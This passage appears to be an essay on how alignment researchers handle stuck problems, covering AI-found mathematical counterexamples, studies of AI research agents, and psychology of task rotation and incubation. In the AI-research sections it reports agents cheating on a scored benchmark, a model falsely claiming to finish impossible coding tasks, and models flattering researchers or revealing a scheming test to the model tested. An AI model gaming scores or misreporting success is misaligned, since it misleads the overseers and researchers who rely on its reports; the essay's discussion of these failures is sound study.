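The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But Aragon points out in *One Tiny Map* that it sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send that point back to all three, so the map has no inverse. A reader can check this by hand. At the second point, for instance, u is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. People had checked the example in Lean within a day, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it independently in another proof assistant,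 Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients in total, and their Jacobian determinant has 1,330. All of the determinant's coefficients except the constant one must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations in 360 unknowns. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) cites Terence Tao's conclusion that, with so many more equations than unknowns, brute force was very unlikely to have found the example. This doesn't explain how it was found, and Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, written within days of the announcement, noted that the details of Alpöge's prompts were not yet public.

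In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Mathew said that one could check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Other people soon explained it. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that Gallagher had an infinite family of examples a day later, and that by 23 July Speyer had a geometric explanation, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao then generalised that idea, with help from Claude Fable 5 on the proofs, to build counterexamples in every dimension above two. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, showed in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) how someone could have found one with very simple mathematics.

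A researcher doing deconfusion mostly wants an explanation. A counterexample alone shows that their conjecture is false, but not what to believe instead.

### Other open problems

The Jacobian result was one of several that year. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) begins its account in May, when a model at OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August another OpenAI model produced the first known group that isn't "sofic", meaning that finite permutations can't approximate it. The same month, an internal Claude model found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, answering a question that goes back to Heinz Hopf. *Calabi-Yau at 50* says the result was accepted because Claude then formalised the whole proof in Lean. In September, according to Kakaes in *Transformation*, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had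 found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and a dispute followed over who deserved the credit.

These successes don't show how often the same models fail, but they do suggest why some of the problems had stayed open. Melanie Matchett Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that believing Erdős's conjecture had probably held mathematicians back. She thought the experts who gathered to study the model's answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. The model's argument also used algebraic number theory, which people working on such problems didn't usually use.

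A smaller case is closer to what most stuck researchers face. Scientific American describes a mathematician named Song who was missing one step in a proof because it involved an object he didn't know well. He and his student Merrick Hua asked ChatGPT, which proved the step after some prodding. Stefan Tudose, who knew the object, then sent them a proof that they considered more general and insightful, and they later found older publications with ideas much like ChatGPT's. ChatGPT had done roughly what a well-read colleague would have, which is valuable because people often fail to think of relevant knowledge from elsewhere, as Gick and Holyoak's experiments showed.

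### Agents with and without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions whose answers no program could grade. These were the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one on how far people can control the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when new data differ from the data a tabular model was trained on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and its own computing budget to write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the results.

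The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the other agent had tried a few signals, failed, and concluded that no usable signal existed, a mistake Steinhardt warned people against.

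The agents also had models review their drafts. Their own model reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. So a model may be more useful to a stuck researcher as a critic than as a replacement. However, both papers were bad, and nobody knows whether the same reviewer would have accepted a good one. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

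Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents problems that a program could mark. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief, each with three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark b, they measured how much of the possible improvement a training method achieved:

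closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if the score on any benchmark doesn't improve. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and none of it on another would therefore score zero.

Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each failure, and their best methods also helped on a benchmark they had never seen. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed methods, taking about six hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their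 own.

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a better model can't explain the difference. Much of it probably comes from the score Chen's agents received after every attempt, which showed whether they were making progress. Even so, 2.4 per cent of their attempts involved cheating, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier result. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge.

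### Carlsmith's argument and the best reply

Carlsmith argues that conceptual alignment research is hard to automate because it is hard to evaluate. Developers can train a model on anything they can grade. Grading is easiest when the goal is to raise a number, as in Chen's study, and hardest for conceptual work, which people can judge only by thinking about it.

Carlsmith points out that when people judge each other's conceptual work, it helps that they usually know a colleague is trying to get things right, whereas a model may have learned to produce whatever its graders like. Even with that help, experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so developers who wanted a model to match the best human work would first have to decide whose idea of "best" to use.

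Carlsmith also gives the best reply. At first, models would only need to match top human researchers. Empirical research looks easier to automate than conceptual research, and developers could then use a huge amount of it to learn which methods of evaluating research are reliable, for example by testing them on questions with known answers. He already finds models decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates. Conceptual work might even be easier to automate in one respect, because it doesn't require waiting for experiments to finish.

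*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) questions whether this is enough. If developers train a model to win people's approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Some won't look like human errors. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Researchers in other sciences can recover from such errors by trying again, but developers who trust a mistaken safety assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anybody finds the mistake.

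That is a strong argument against handing over a whole safety assessment. It has less force against asking a model to help with one definition, where the researcher can take months to notice an error and nobody gets hurt. But it does count against the common habit of having several copies of a model check an idea. Suppose five copies check it, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a flaw. If they err independently, all five will miss it about 0.2 per cent of the time. If they all have the same blind spot, they will all miss it 30 per cent of the time. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so the real figure may well be closer to 30 per cent.

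### What theorists report

*What comes with cheap math?* is an alignment theorist's account of two months of "vibe research" in 2026, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. The theorist and Anson Berns were studying when one logical inductor, a kind of reasoner Garrabrant defined, can justifiably trust another. They hoped this would say something about when people can trust AI. Claude wrote the proofs and checked them in Lean. The theorist didn't read the Lean files but asked Claude how closely they matched the written claims, which exposed big gaps several times.

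The theorist could "just keep going and keep making progress", but couldn't say with confidence that the work went faster than it would have without AI. It still took weeks to check that the Lean statements matched the written explanations, that the explanations matched the intuitions behind them, and that the intuitions matched reality. Lean doesn't check any of this. The theorist thinks it is now much easier to fool oneself with mathematics, because a model will attempt whatever the researcher asks and can easily patch a weak argument by adding an assumption.

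A researcher who asks a model for a theorem supporting a shaky definition will probably get one, and flattery in research may look more like this than like praise. Carlsmith similarly worries that when a model is asked to help with a plan, its answer may play to the biases of the person who asked. Models may also falsely claim success. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29 per cent of samples, and a stuck problem may well be impossible as stated. A simple precaution is to ask for a proof in one session and a refutation in another, without revealing which answer one hopes for.

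John Wentworth is warier. In 2024 he and Lorell found models almost always useless for anything novel. By August 2026, Claude was writing all the code for his everyday experiments, but he still thought its interpretations and suggestions for next steps were mostly useless. He will let a model search for a proof that Lean can check, but he tries to avoid using one in ways where it seems to be thinking with or for him. That would rule out using a model as the listener when talking through a half-formed idea. One of his readers uses the looser test of whether he could defend the result alone at a whiteboard, and says he almost never could.

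Models have had more success at finding flaws in precisely stated proposals. After Lorell's proof, a reader suggested a stricter version of the theorem. Another reader posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5, and the first reader agreed the stricter version was false and turned to a weaker one.

### Whether the bottleneck moves to stating the problem

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on Lean, told Roytburg that people have tried to get machines to ask questions, "and they're abysmal". If models can prove or refute whatever anyone can state, the work left for people is stating it. In some of the year's results, a person supplied the question and a model answered it. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) began when somebody told ChatGPT that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a related conjecture might also have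 a small counterexample. The model found one from that single prompt.

The claim goes too far in one way, because an exact statement isn't always enough. The Jacobian conjecture is still open in two dimensions, where its statement is just as clear. Kirgis's agents had clear questions in English, written by experts, and got almost nowhere. Chen's agents had a score as well as clear questions, and didn't need anyone's suggestions. So a researcher needs to supply a way to tell whether an answer is right, more than a question.

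For a pre-formal problem, that was already the bottleneck. Models don't remove it, but they may greatly reduce the time spent on a wrong definition. De Blanc tested his method on a corridor of four or five cells. A researcher today could write down ten candidate definitions of "keeping the same goal", ask a model to find a small world for each where it gives an absurd answer, and check each world by hand. The researcher would still have to judge which answers are absurd.

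## Keeping several problems in rotation

A researcher who has rejected ten definitions of "keeping the same goal" may not have an eleventh to try, but they can still work on another problem. Researchers who rotate keep a small set of open problems, work on one at a time, and check whether each new result or method helps with the others. Time away from a problem may loosen their attachment to an approach that isn't working, a method from one problem may work on another, and they can keep finishing things while one problem is blocked. The evidence for rotating over months or years comes from case studies and scientists' recollections, while the experiments tested people switching between tasks within a single session.

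### A dozen problems, mostly dormant

In *Ten Lessons I Wish I Had Been Taught* (1997), the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota reports that the physicist Richard Feynman advised people to keep a dozen favourite problems in mind, most of them dormant, and to try every new trick or result they come across on all twelve. Once in a while one will work, and other people will call them a genius. The account is second-hand, and Rota doesn't say how often Feynman's own tricks worked.

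Suppose a new method has a 1 per cent chance of helping with any given problem. Someone who tries it on twelve problems has about an 11 per cent chance of at least one success, if the chances are independent, but the chance for each problem is still 1 per cent. A long list is therefore more useful to someone who would be happy to solve any of the twelve than to an alignment researcher who needs one specific answer.

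The habit may still help with that one problem. Asking whether each new method bears on it gives a researcher the kind of hint that helped people in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, although the researcher's hint will usually be wrong.

Rota also thought that even the best mathematicians rely on a few tricks. An older number theorist had disparaged Paul Erdős for this, but when Rota read David Hilbert's papers on invariant theory, he found that Hilbert kept reusing a few tricks too. If Rota was right, a researcher's favourite methods are also worth trying on a problem that has been dormant for a while.

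In his 1986 talk, Hamming said that great scientists have between ten and twenty important problems that they are looking for a way to attack. This is in tension with his rule that a problem isn't important unless there is a way to attack it, but it allows a pre-formal problem onto the list. When these scientists see an idea that bears on one of their problems, they drop everything else and pursue it. Hamming told a story, which he couldn't vouch for, about physicists at Berkeley who had collected data that would have revealed nuclear fission. They were busy building more equipment and didn't analyse the data in time, so researchers in Europe found fission first. Following Feynman's advice takes a few minutes per idea, while following Hamming's can take weeks if the idea doesn't help.

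The psychologist Howard Gruber found a looser arrangement in Charles Darwin's notebooks, which he called a network of enterprise. An enterprise is a long-lasting line of work that can lead to many projects and may lie dormant for years. In the late 1830s, Darwin kept separate private notebooks on how species change and on the mind, while publishing on geology. He presented a paper on the action of earthworms in 1837 and published a book about it in 1881. Gruber argued that someone with several enterprises can keep working productively when one stalls.

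Darwin spent most of the years from 1846 to 1854 on barnacles. He later wrote that this work had helped him discuss classification in *On the Origin of Species*, but he doubted that it had been worth so much time. So even a side project that produced publications and helped with the main problem may have taken too much time. Gruber studied Darwin because of his achievements, and we don't know how many people with equally wide interests finished nothing.

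### Directions that inform one another

Alignment researchers can rotate between closely related problems. Mark Xu advises researchers who see several possible next steps to search breadth-first, which means going a short way in each direction before going far in any. He thinks ideas from one direction often help in another. Searching this way also keeps researchers from spending too long in a dead end, provided that at least one direction is good.

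How much time this saves depends on what a short look can reveal. Suppose there are four directions, only one of which will work, and each takes 20 days to follow to the end. A researcher who finishes each direction before starting the next needs 50 days on average. One who gives each direction a day in turn, and learns nothing until a direction is finished, needs between 77 and 80 days. But if two days on each direction are enough to identify the one that works, the researcher needs only 26 days: 8 to compare all four and 18 more to finish the best one. After that comparison, it makes sense to stop rotating.

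Jeremy Gillen planned a rotation in September 2023, after his time on the MIRI team. In the dialogue published by Bird Concept and colleagues, he said he would spend the next couple of months practising on problems as similar as possible to those that had stopped the team, writing up the parts of his thinking that seemed valuable and safe to share, and exploring two research problems from the previous month that still looked promising. The practice problems included proving that an optimisation or inference algorithm is sound and finding out which assumptions the proof needs. He also listed problems similar to formalising heuristic arguments, which ARC had moved to after ELK.

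Similar problems make it easier to notice when a method for one also works on another. For instance, a technique that works on a simple case of self-reference might also work on the team's Bayes-net agent, which had to model its own planning. But similar problems are less likely to introduce the researcher to unfamiliar methods. At the time of the dialogue, Gillen had only categories of problems and no specific ones yet.

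### What happens when people switch

In *"Switching On" creativity*, Lu, Akinola and Mason (2017) randomly assigned people to divide their time between two creative tasks by alternating continually, switching once at the halfway point, or switching whenever they liked. The people who alternated continually did best, both in an experiment on divergent thinking, where people come up with many ideas, and in one on convergent thinking, where they look for a single right answer.

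Lu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to a reduction in fixation, the tendency to cling to a familiar approach. Gulf Times' *Want to be more creative* quotes them as saying that people who didn't step away at regular intervals were more likely to write "new" ideas that closely resembled their previous one. These people may have felt they were on a roll. If it is hard to notice that your own ideas have gone stale, a researcher should decide in advance when to switch problems.

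In four further studies, Lu and colleagues found that people overwhelmingly did not choose to switch continually. Columbia Business School's *Stop stressing so much about multitasking* adds that, among people who could choose, those who switched more often did better. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because people who were already doing well may have had more energy for switching.

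Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. The entry *"Switching On" creativity* in FORRT's replication database records one successful replication, published in 2025, but gives no effect size. *Effects of task characteristics and task-switching on remote associates test problem solving* (Sio, Lortie-Forgues and Marsh, 2024) found no benefit to accuracy from switching. Participants saw three words, such as "stick", "maker" and "point", and had to find a fourth that goes with all of them ("match").

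In Sio and colleagues' first experiment, 100 people worked on 24 puzzles online. They had 30 uninterrupted seconds for each of half the puzzles, and three turns of 10 seconds for each of the others, with other puzzles in between. They solved 40 per cent without switching and 35 per cent with it. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to less than one puzzle in twelve. An earlier laboratory study that Sio worked on, with the same schedule, found that switching helped, especially when a puzzle contained misleading information. Sio and colleagues suspected that online participants were more distracted, and that the switches interrupted them before they could finish a line of search. They then tried two turns of 15 seconds with another 150 people, who solved 34 per cent with or without switching.

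In the first experiment, switching made people's successive guesses slightly less similar in meaning, which suggests that they were searching more widely. A wider search doesn't help much if people don't have time to follow up on what they find.

Other experiments show that switching tasks can hurt performance on the next one. In 2009, the organisational psychologist Sophie Leroy had people work on word puzzles and then judge job applicants' résumés. When she interrupted them before they had finished the puzzles, part of their attention stayed on the puzzles and they did worse on the résumés. Leroy called this attention residue. Finishing the puzzles prevented it only if people had also been under time pressure, which seems to have helped them stop thinking about the task.

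Researchers who switch away from an open alignment problem nearly always leave it unfinished, so they may keep thinking about it during the next task. This attention residue will probably make their work on that task worse, and Columbia Business School lists errors, slower work, forgetting and poorer writing among the known drawbacks of switching. But it may also make them more likely to notice that a new method applies to the stuck problem. Leroy measured performance on the new task, not whether lingering thoughts helped with the old one.

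Neel Nanda warns researchers that they will learn nothing if they switch all the time without exploring anything properly. The time lost to switching depends on how long a problem takes to get back into. If it takes an hour, someone who switches every two hours loses half their time, and someone who switches once in a 40-hour week loses 2.5 per cent. A researcher with Feynman's dozen problems avoids most of this loss because nearly all of them are dormant, and a quick test doesn't require remembering every detail. It seems sensible to keep a long list of dormant problems but only two or three active ones, and to work on each active problem for days at a time. Nobody appears to have tested this on research problems, and the turns in Sio's experiments lasted seconds.

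### An arrangement for one researcher

Suppose a researcher is stuck on what it means for an agent to keep the same goal when its concepts change. For a related problem they can solve, they look for small worlds in which de Blanc's method finds more than one best map between the old model and the new. A computer can search many worlds with only a few states. For the writing task, they explain de Blanc's method to people who have never heard of it. Their week might look like this:

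| Work | When | What triggers a return to the stuck problem |
|---|---|---|
| Related problem | Monday to Wednesday | Two equally good maps give the agent different goals |
| Writing | Thursday and Friday morning | The explanation needs a claim that depends on the stuck problem |
| Testing new methods | Half an hour on Friday afternoon | A method suggests a first calculation that the researcher can name |

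If none of these happens within six weeks, the researcher goes back anyway. Each return lasts at least two full days.

The Friday test could produce a trigger quickly. Suppose the researcher tries the trick from the camera example, swapping the diamond and the hacker, on de Blanc's method. They imagine an agent that wants a ball to be in box A. In its old model, a machine drops the ball, out of sight, into box A or box B with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Its new model also has two boxes, 1 and 2, but pulling a lever makes box 1 more likely.

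The old model treats A and B alike except for their names, so matching box 1 with either one gives equally accurate predictions. But the agent should pull the lever under one match and leave it alone under the other. Accurate prediction therefore isn't enough to define what it means to keep the same goal. The researcher can return to the stuck problem with the narrower question of what else could connect "A" to one of the new boxes.

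Before each switch, the researcher writes down where they are and what they will do first when they come back. In 2018, Sophie Leroy and Theresa Glomb found that a short plan like this reduced attention residue (lingering thoughts about the previous task) when people had to leave a task unfinished. The plan also makes it quicker to resume, since the researcher doesn't have to work out what they were doing.

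The writing task gives the researcher something to finish while the main problem is blocked, and the first version doesn't have to be final. Rota says the mathematician Frederick Riesz would publish a rough version of an idea in an obscure Hungarian journal, a fuller one in a series of notes a few years later, and the definitive paper some years after that. Similarly, the researcher can post a short explanation now and add the two boxes in the next version.

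The related problem is the most likely to take over the researcher's time, because they can always search a slightly larger world. If it has produced nothing they can use on the stuck problem by the six-week date, they should replace it, even if it is going well.

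## Setting a problem aside on purpose

A researcher who rotates leaves a stuck problem to get something else done, but they can also leave it because a break might help them solve it. Psychologists use "incubation" to mean setting aside a problem you have worked on and intend to return to. If people then do better than they would have by working straight through, the gain is called an incubation effect. Researchers have looked for this effect in more than a hundred studies, mostly using tasks that take minutes. For problems that take weeks or longer, the evidence is a diary study and some famous recollections.

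### Poincaré's omnibus

In *L'Invention Mathématique*, the mathematician Henri Poincaré describes spending fifteen days trying to prove that a certain kind of function couldn't exist. He sat at his table for an hour or two each day and got nowhere. One evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep, and by morning he had established that some functions of this kind did exist. Soon afterwards he went on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain of it, carried on with his conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

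Poincaré had similar experiences while walking on a cliff by the sea, after giving up in disgust on some arithmetic questions, and in the street during his military service. He concluded that his mind had been working unconsciously. He thought such work was fruitful only if days of deliberate and apparently useless effort came before it and more deliberate work came after. The later work was needed partly to check the results, because an inspiration can feel just as certain when it is wrong. He had noticed this especially with ideas that came to him while he was half asleep in bed.

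Graham Wallas later drew on Poincaré's essay to divide creative thinking into four stages. In preparation, a person works on the problem deliberately. In incubation they leave it alone, in illumination the idea arrives, and in verification they check whether it is right.

Stories like these are weak evidence. Gilhooly (2016) points out in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* that Poincaré was recalling events from nearly 30 years earlier, although he was still an active mathematician and could have used recent examples. Other well-known stories, such as Kekulé discovering the structure of benzene in a dream, have turned out to be false. Poincaré also doesn't say how often he came back from an excursion without an idea.

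### What the experiments measure

In a typical experiment, one group might work on a problem for 20 minutes without stopping. The other works for 10 minutes, does something unrelated for a while, and then works for another 10. Both groups work for the same total time, so if the second group does better, extra working time can't be the reason. Some of the problems are puzzles with one answer, and others are divergent tasks, such as listing as many unusual uses as possible for a brick.

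Sio and Ormerod combined 117 such studies in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009). According to Gilhooly, the average effect of a break was 0.29 standard deviations. Breaks helped more with divergent tasks than with puzzles, and more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand. They helped less when people filled them with a demanding task. On word puzzles, an easy task during the break worked better than rest, which surprised Sio and Ormerod.

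Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) found an average effect of 0.393 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.253 to 0.533) in a more recent meta-analysis of creative tasks, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, which covered 195 results from 52 studies. How demanding the break was made no clear difference in their data.

Suppose we pick at random one person who took a break and one who did not. If breaks had no effect, the first person would do better half the time. If scores follow a bell curve, the first person does better about 58 times in 100 with an average effect of 0.29, and about 61 times in 100 with an average effect of 0.393.

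A stuck researcher cares more about the chance of solving the problem at all. If performance follows a bell curve and a break shifts that curve by d standard deviations, someone who would succeed with probability p without a break would succeed with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d) after one. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

| Chance without a break | With an effect of 0.29 | With an effect of 0.393 |
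|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 65% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 2.7% |

A break would therefore be well worth taking if it didn't use up working time, although on a hard problem it would usually be followed by more failure. In the example above, the group that took a break finished later than the other group, and we can't tell from the comparison how the first group would have done if it had worked through the break. Someone who can do other useful work during the break loses little, which is a reason to combine incubation with rotation.

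### Why a break might help

People may keep thinking about the problem when they are supposed to be doing something else. If so, they should do worse at the other task than people who have only that task to do. Gilhooly and his colleagues tested this in two experiments and found no loss. In one of them, people were better at mentally rotating shapes when they did it during a break than when it was their only task. Gilhooly thinks this explanation can safely be ruled out. However, in *What's behind deliberation?*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) found that task-related thoughts during a break predicted better performance afterwards, even after they controlled for motivation and earlier performance. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to dismiss the explanation completely.

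Another possibility is that a break helps people forget a wrong approach. Steven Smith gave people word puzzles with misleading clues, and those who failed took breaks of different lengths. They were more likely to solve a puzzle if they had forgotten its clue, and longer breaks led to more forgetting. In a 2004 experiment by Segal, people worked on a geometry puzzle until they felt stuck, then spent either 4 or 12 minutes on a crossword or browsing through newspapers. Those who took a break did better than those who didn't, but neither its length nor the activity mattered. Segal concluded that it was enough to stop attending to the problem for a while. (Liu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on what kind of clue people had received, but their abstract calls the effect of misleading clues "stronger and more negative", which is too unclear to count for either side.)

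Forgetting wrong approaches can't explain every result, because breaks can help before people have tried anything. In another of Gilhooly's experiments, some people read the instructions for a divergent task and then did something else before starting. They did better than people who took a break partway through, who did better than people who took no break. In a related experiment, rotating shapes during the break helped more with a verbal task, and solving anagrams helped more with a spatial one. If breaks worked by making people forget, activities similar to the task should have helped more, since they interfere more with memory.

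Gilhooly therefore favours unconscious work as the explanation, as Poincaré did. He reaches this conclusion largely by elimination, using results from divergent tasks in his own laboratory. Even if he is right, unconscious work has limits. Poincaré wrote that it never produces the result of a long calculation, and Gilhooly argues that multiplying 364 by 279 requires keeping the intermediate results consciously in mind. He thinks unconscious work is more likely to consist of activation spreading from one idea to associated ideas until two of them connect. That could produce the thought that two sets of transformations are the same, but it probably couldn't produce a proof.

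A researcher may also come across a useful cue during the break, and notice it because the unsolved problem is still on their mind. This can't explain much of the effect in laboratory studies where people spend the break looking at digits on a screen. It may matter more for a researcher who reads papers and talks to colleagues during a break of several weeks.

The most ordinary explanation for why a break helps is that people recover from fatigue, which Poincaré also considered. This doesn't fit well with Sio and Ormerod's finding that, for word puzzles, doing an easy task during the break helped more than resting. It also doesn't explain why a break helps people who have only just read the instructions. People might still recover from one particular kind of effort, such as searching for words, and several of these explanations could be true at once.

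### Letting the mind wander

If an easy task helps more than rest or a demanding task, it may be because it leaves the mind free to wander. Baird, Smallwood and colleagues tested this with 145 students in *Inspired by Distraction* (2012). The students spent two minutes listing unusual uses for each of two objects. One group then had no break, while the others spent 12 minutes sitting quietly, doing an easy task or doing a harder one. In the easy task, they saw a series of digits and had to say whether the occasional coloured one was odd or even. In the harder task, they had to remember the previous digit, which leaves less room for other thoughts.

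Afterwards all the students worked on the same two objects again and on two new ones. Those who had done the easy task improved more on the old objects than any other group. There was no significant difference on the new objects, so the easy task hadn't just made people more creative or less tired. But neither rest nor the harder task was significantly better than no break. The evidence about mind wandering was also weak, since the easy-task group rated their mind wandering at 2.47 on a five-point scale and the harder-task group at 2.15.

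Murray, Liang and colleagues, in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?* (2024), repeated the main comparison with more people. In their second study, the closer replication, 256 people listed uses for a marble or a balloon, did an easy or a hard digit task for 12 minutes, and then listed uses for the same object again. When interrupted during the break, people doing the easy task said their minds were elsewhere 44 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the hard task. The two groups' later ideas scored almost the same, at 2.48 and 2.51 out of 5. Murray and colleagues report that two other teams, Smeekens and Kane in 2016 and Steindorf and colleagues later, also found no relationship between mind wandering during a break and the ideas that followed.

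Murray's studies count against mind wandering as an explanation, but they leave open whether breaks help, because they didn't include a group that worked without one. The failures to replicate the mind-wandering effect have had less attention than the original finding. By April 2021, Baird and colleagues' paper had 914 citations, 537 of them since 2017. Smeekens and Kane's paper had 93 in the same four years.

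### Physicists and writers at work

In *When the Muses Strike*, Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019) report two studies of people working on their own problems. Every night for one or two weeks, 72 theoretical physicists and 113 professional writers filled in a short survey. They described their most important creative idea of the day, if they had one, and what they had been doing and thinking about when it came. About one idea in five came when the person was neither working nor thinking about the problem.

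Ideas came in this way more often when people had been stuck. In the first study, 26 per cent of ideas about stuck problems came away from work in this way, compared with 14 per cent of ideas about problems that were going steadily. In the second study, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. This is the best evidence that something like Poincaré's experience happens to working scientists. But roughly three-quarters or more of the ideas about stuck problems came while people were working on the problem or thinking about it. Gable and colleagues didn't compare the number of ideas per hour, so time away from work may well have been less productive than time at the desk.

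People rated the ideas they had away from work as neither better nor worse than their other ideas. Gable and colleagues also asked whether each idea had felt like an "aha" moment. In the first study, people initially rated "aha" ideas about one point higher for importance, on a seven-point scale, than their other ideas, but most of that advantage had gone six months later. In the second study it had disappeared after three months. These results support checking such ideas, as Poincaré did.

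### The studies we may not see

If journals prefer positive results, the published averages will be too high. Baird's experiment had about 36 people in each group. With groups that size, a difference must be at least about 0.47 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is more than the average effect in either meta-analysis. Suppose the true effect is 0.29 and a hundred laboratories each run an experiment of this size. Only about 22 will get a significant result in the expected direction, and their estimates will average about 0.6. If only those results are published, readers will think breaks are about twice as effective as they are.

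Something like this seems to have happened in research on creativity training. *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* (Sio and Lortie-Forgues, 2024) combined 169 studies, 48 of them unpublished, and found an average benefit of 0.53 standard deviations. Adjusting for publication bias by several methods lowered the estimate to between 0.29 and 0.32. Sio also co-wrote the 2009 meta-analysis of incubation.

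We can't assume the same discount applies to breaks, because training studies often take place in classrooms, which are hard to control, and the people who developed a programme sometimes evaluate it themselves. But if the incubation studies were equally biased, the true average would be about 0.17 instead of 0.29. A break would then raise a 10 per cent chance of success to 13 per cent instead of 16.

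### From minutes to years

An alignment researcher who has been stuck for a year has already had several hundred breaks, counting nights. Even during his fifteen fruitless days, Poincaré spent only an hour or two a day at his table. The experiments compare a break with no break, so they don't show whether a week or a month away adds anything to the nights and weekends a researcher already takes off. Segal found no advantage in a 12-minute break over a 4-minute one, but that is very little evidence about breaks that last months.

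Laboratory puzzles also differ from open problems in that the solver already has the necessary knowledge. Someone listing uses for a brick only has to recall what they know. Poincaré likewise already knew the non-Euclidean geometry that he connected with his functions, and Garrabrant already had exact tests and working algorithms for his two goals when he saw how to unify them on the way to work. But a researcher who wants to know what it means for an agent to keep the same goal may need a concept that nobody has invented, so there may be nothing in memory that a break could help connect.

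An answer to a pre-formal problem is also harder to verify. Poincaré's idea on the omnibus was an exact mathematical claim, so he could check it at home. A researcher who thinks of an answer to a pre-formal problem on a walk may feel just as certain but have no proof to attempt. They would first have to turn the idea into a definition and try it on a toy case, such as the agent with two boxes.

Psychologists who study incubation are also cautious about applying their results to larger problems. Gilhooly says his explanation applies best to fairly small problems that draw on a lot of knowledge, and that larger real-life problems need further study. Murray and colleagues suggest that breakthroughs on problems people care about may take hours, days or weeks, and recommend diary methods like Gable's.

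If the findings did carry over, a researcher should make a serious attempt before taking a break, since longer preparation went with larger effects. Poincaré worked for days before setting a problem aside, so one bad morning wouldn't meet his standard. It would make sense to spend the break on something fairly easy and different in kind, such as drawing or gardening after a week of writing. The two meta-analyses disagree about how much the difficulty of the break activity matters, so it isn't worth giving up useful work to find the perfect distraction.

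A researcher returning to the problem should give it more than a few minutes. Poincaré said that the first half-hour after a rest often produced nothing, and that the decisive idea then came suddenly. A note about the next step makes a problem easier to resume, but it can also bring back the approach that wasn't working. To get some of the benefit of both the note and a fresh start, the researcher could write the note before the break, then spend the first session back restating the problem from memory before reading it.

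## Telling useful waiting from avoidance

Someone who sets a problem aside to let it incubate and someone who avoids it have both stopped working on it, and both may say they are giving it time. Avoidance means staying away from the part that matters because it is unpleasant or uncertain, and people may not realise they are doing it. Most advice on telling the two apart comes from researchers who argue from their own habits or from the history of science. Psychologists have studied delay in experiments, but mainly on tasks with deadlines.

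### A few days, or more than a year

Mark Xu would start to worry if he spent more than about three days in one of his four modes of work, such as deciding what an AI should report, without moving to another, because in his kind of theory the feedback comes from moving between modes. Within days or weeks, he also wants to be able to point to units of progress, which are concrete products such as an example, an algorithm or a counterexample. He doesn't count a feeling of understanding more unless he can support it with one of these.

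A commenter objected that Darwin would have failed this test. Once Darwin accepted that species change, he took about a year and a half to work out why. He saw within months that breeders change animals by choosing which ones to breed, but he didn't see how nature could do the choosing. He read, wrote and talked to breeders, and stayed confused. Natural selection came to him soon after he read Thomas Malthus on population. (The commenter says this happened in a carriage, but in Darwin's autobiography the carriage ride belongs to a later problem, why related species grow more different over time.)

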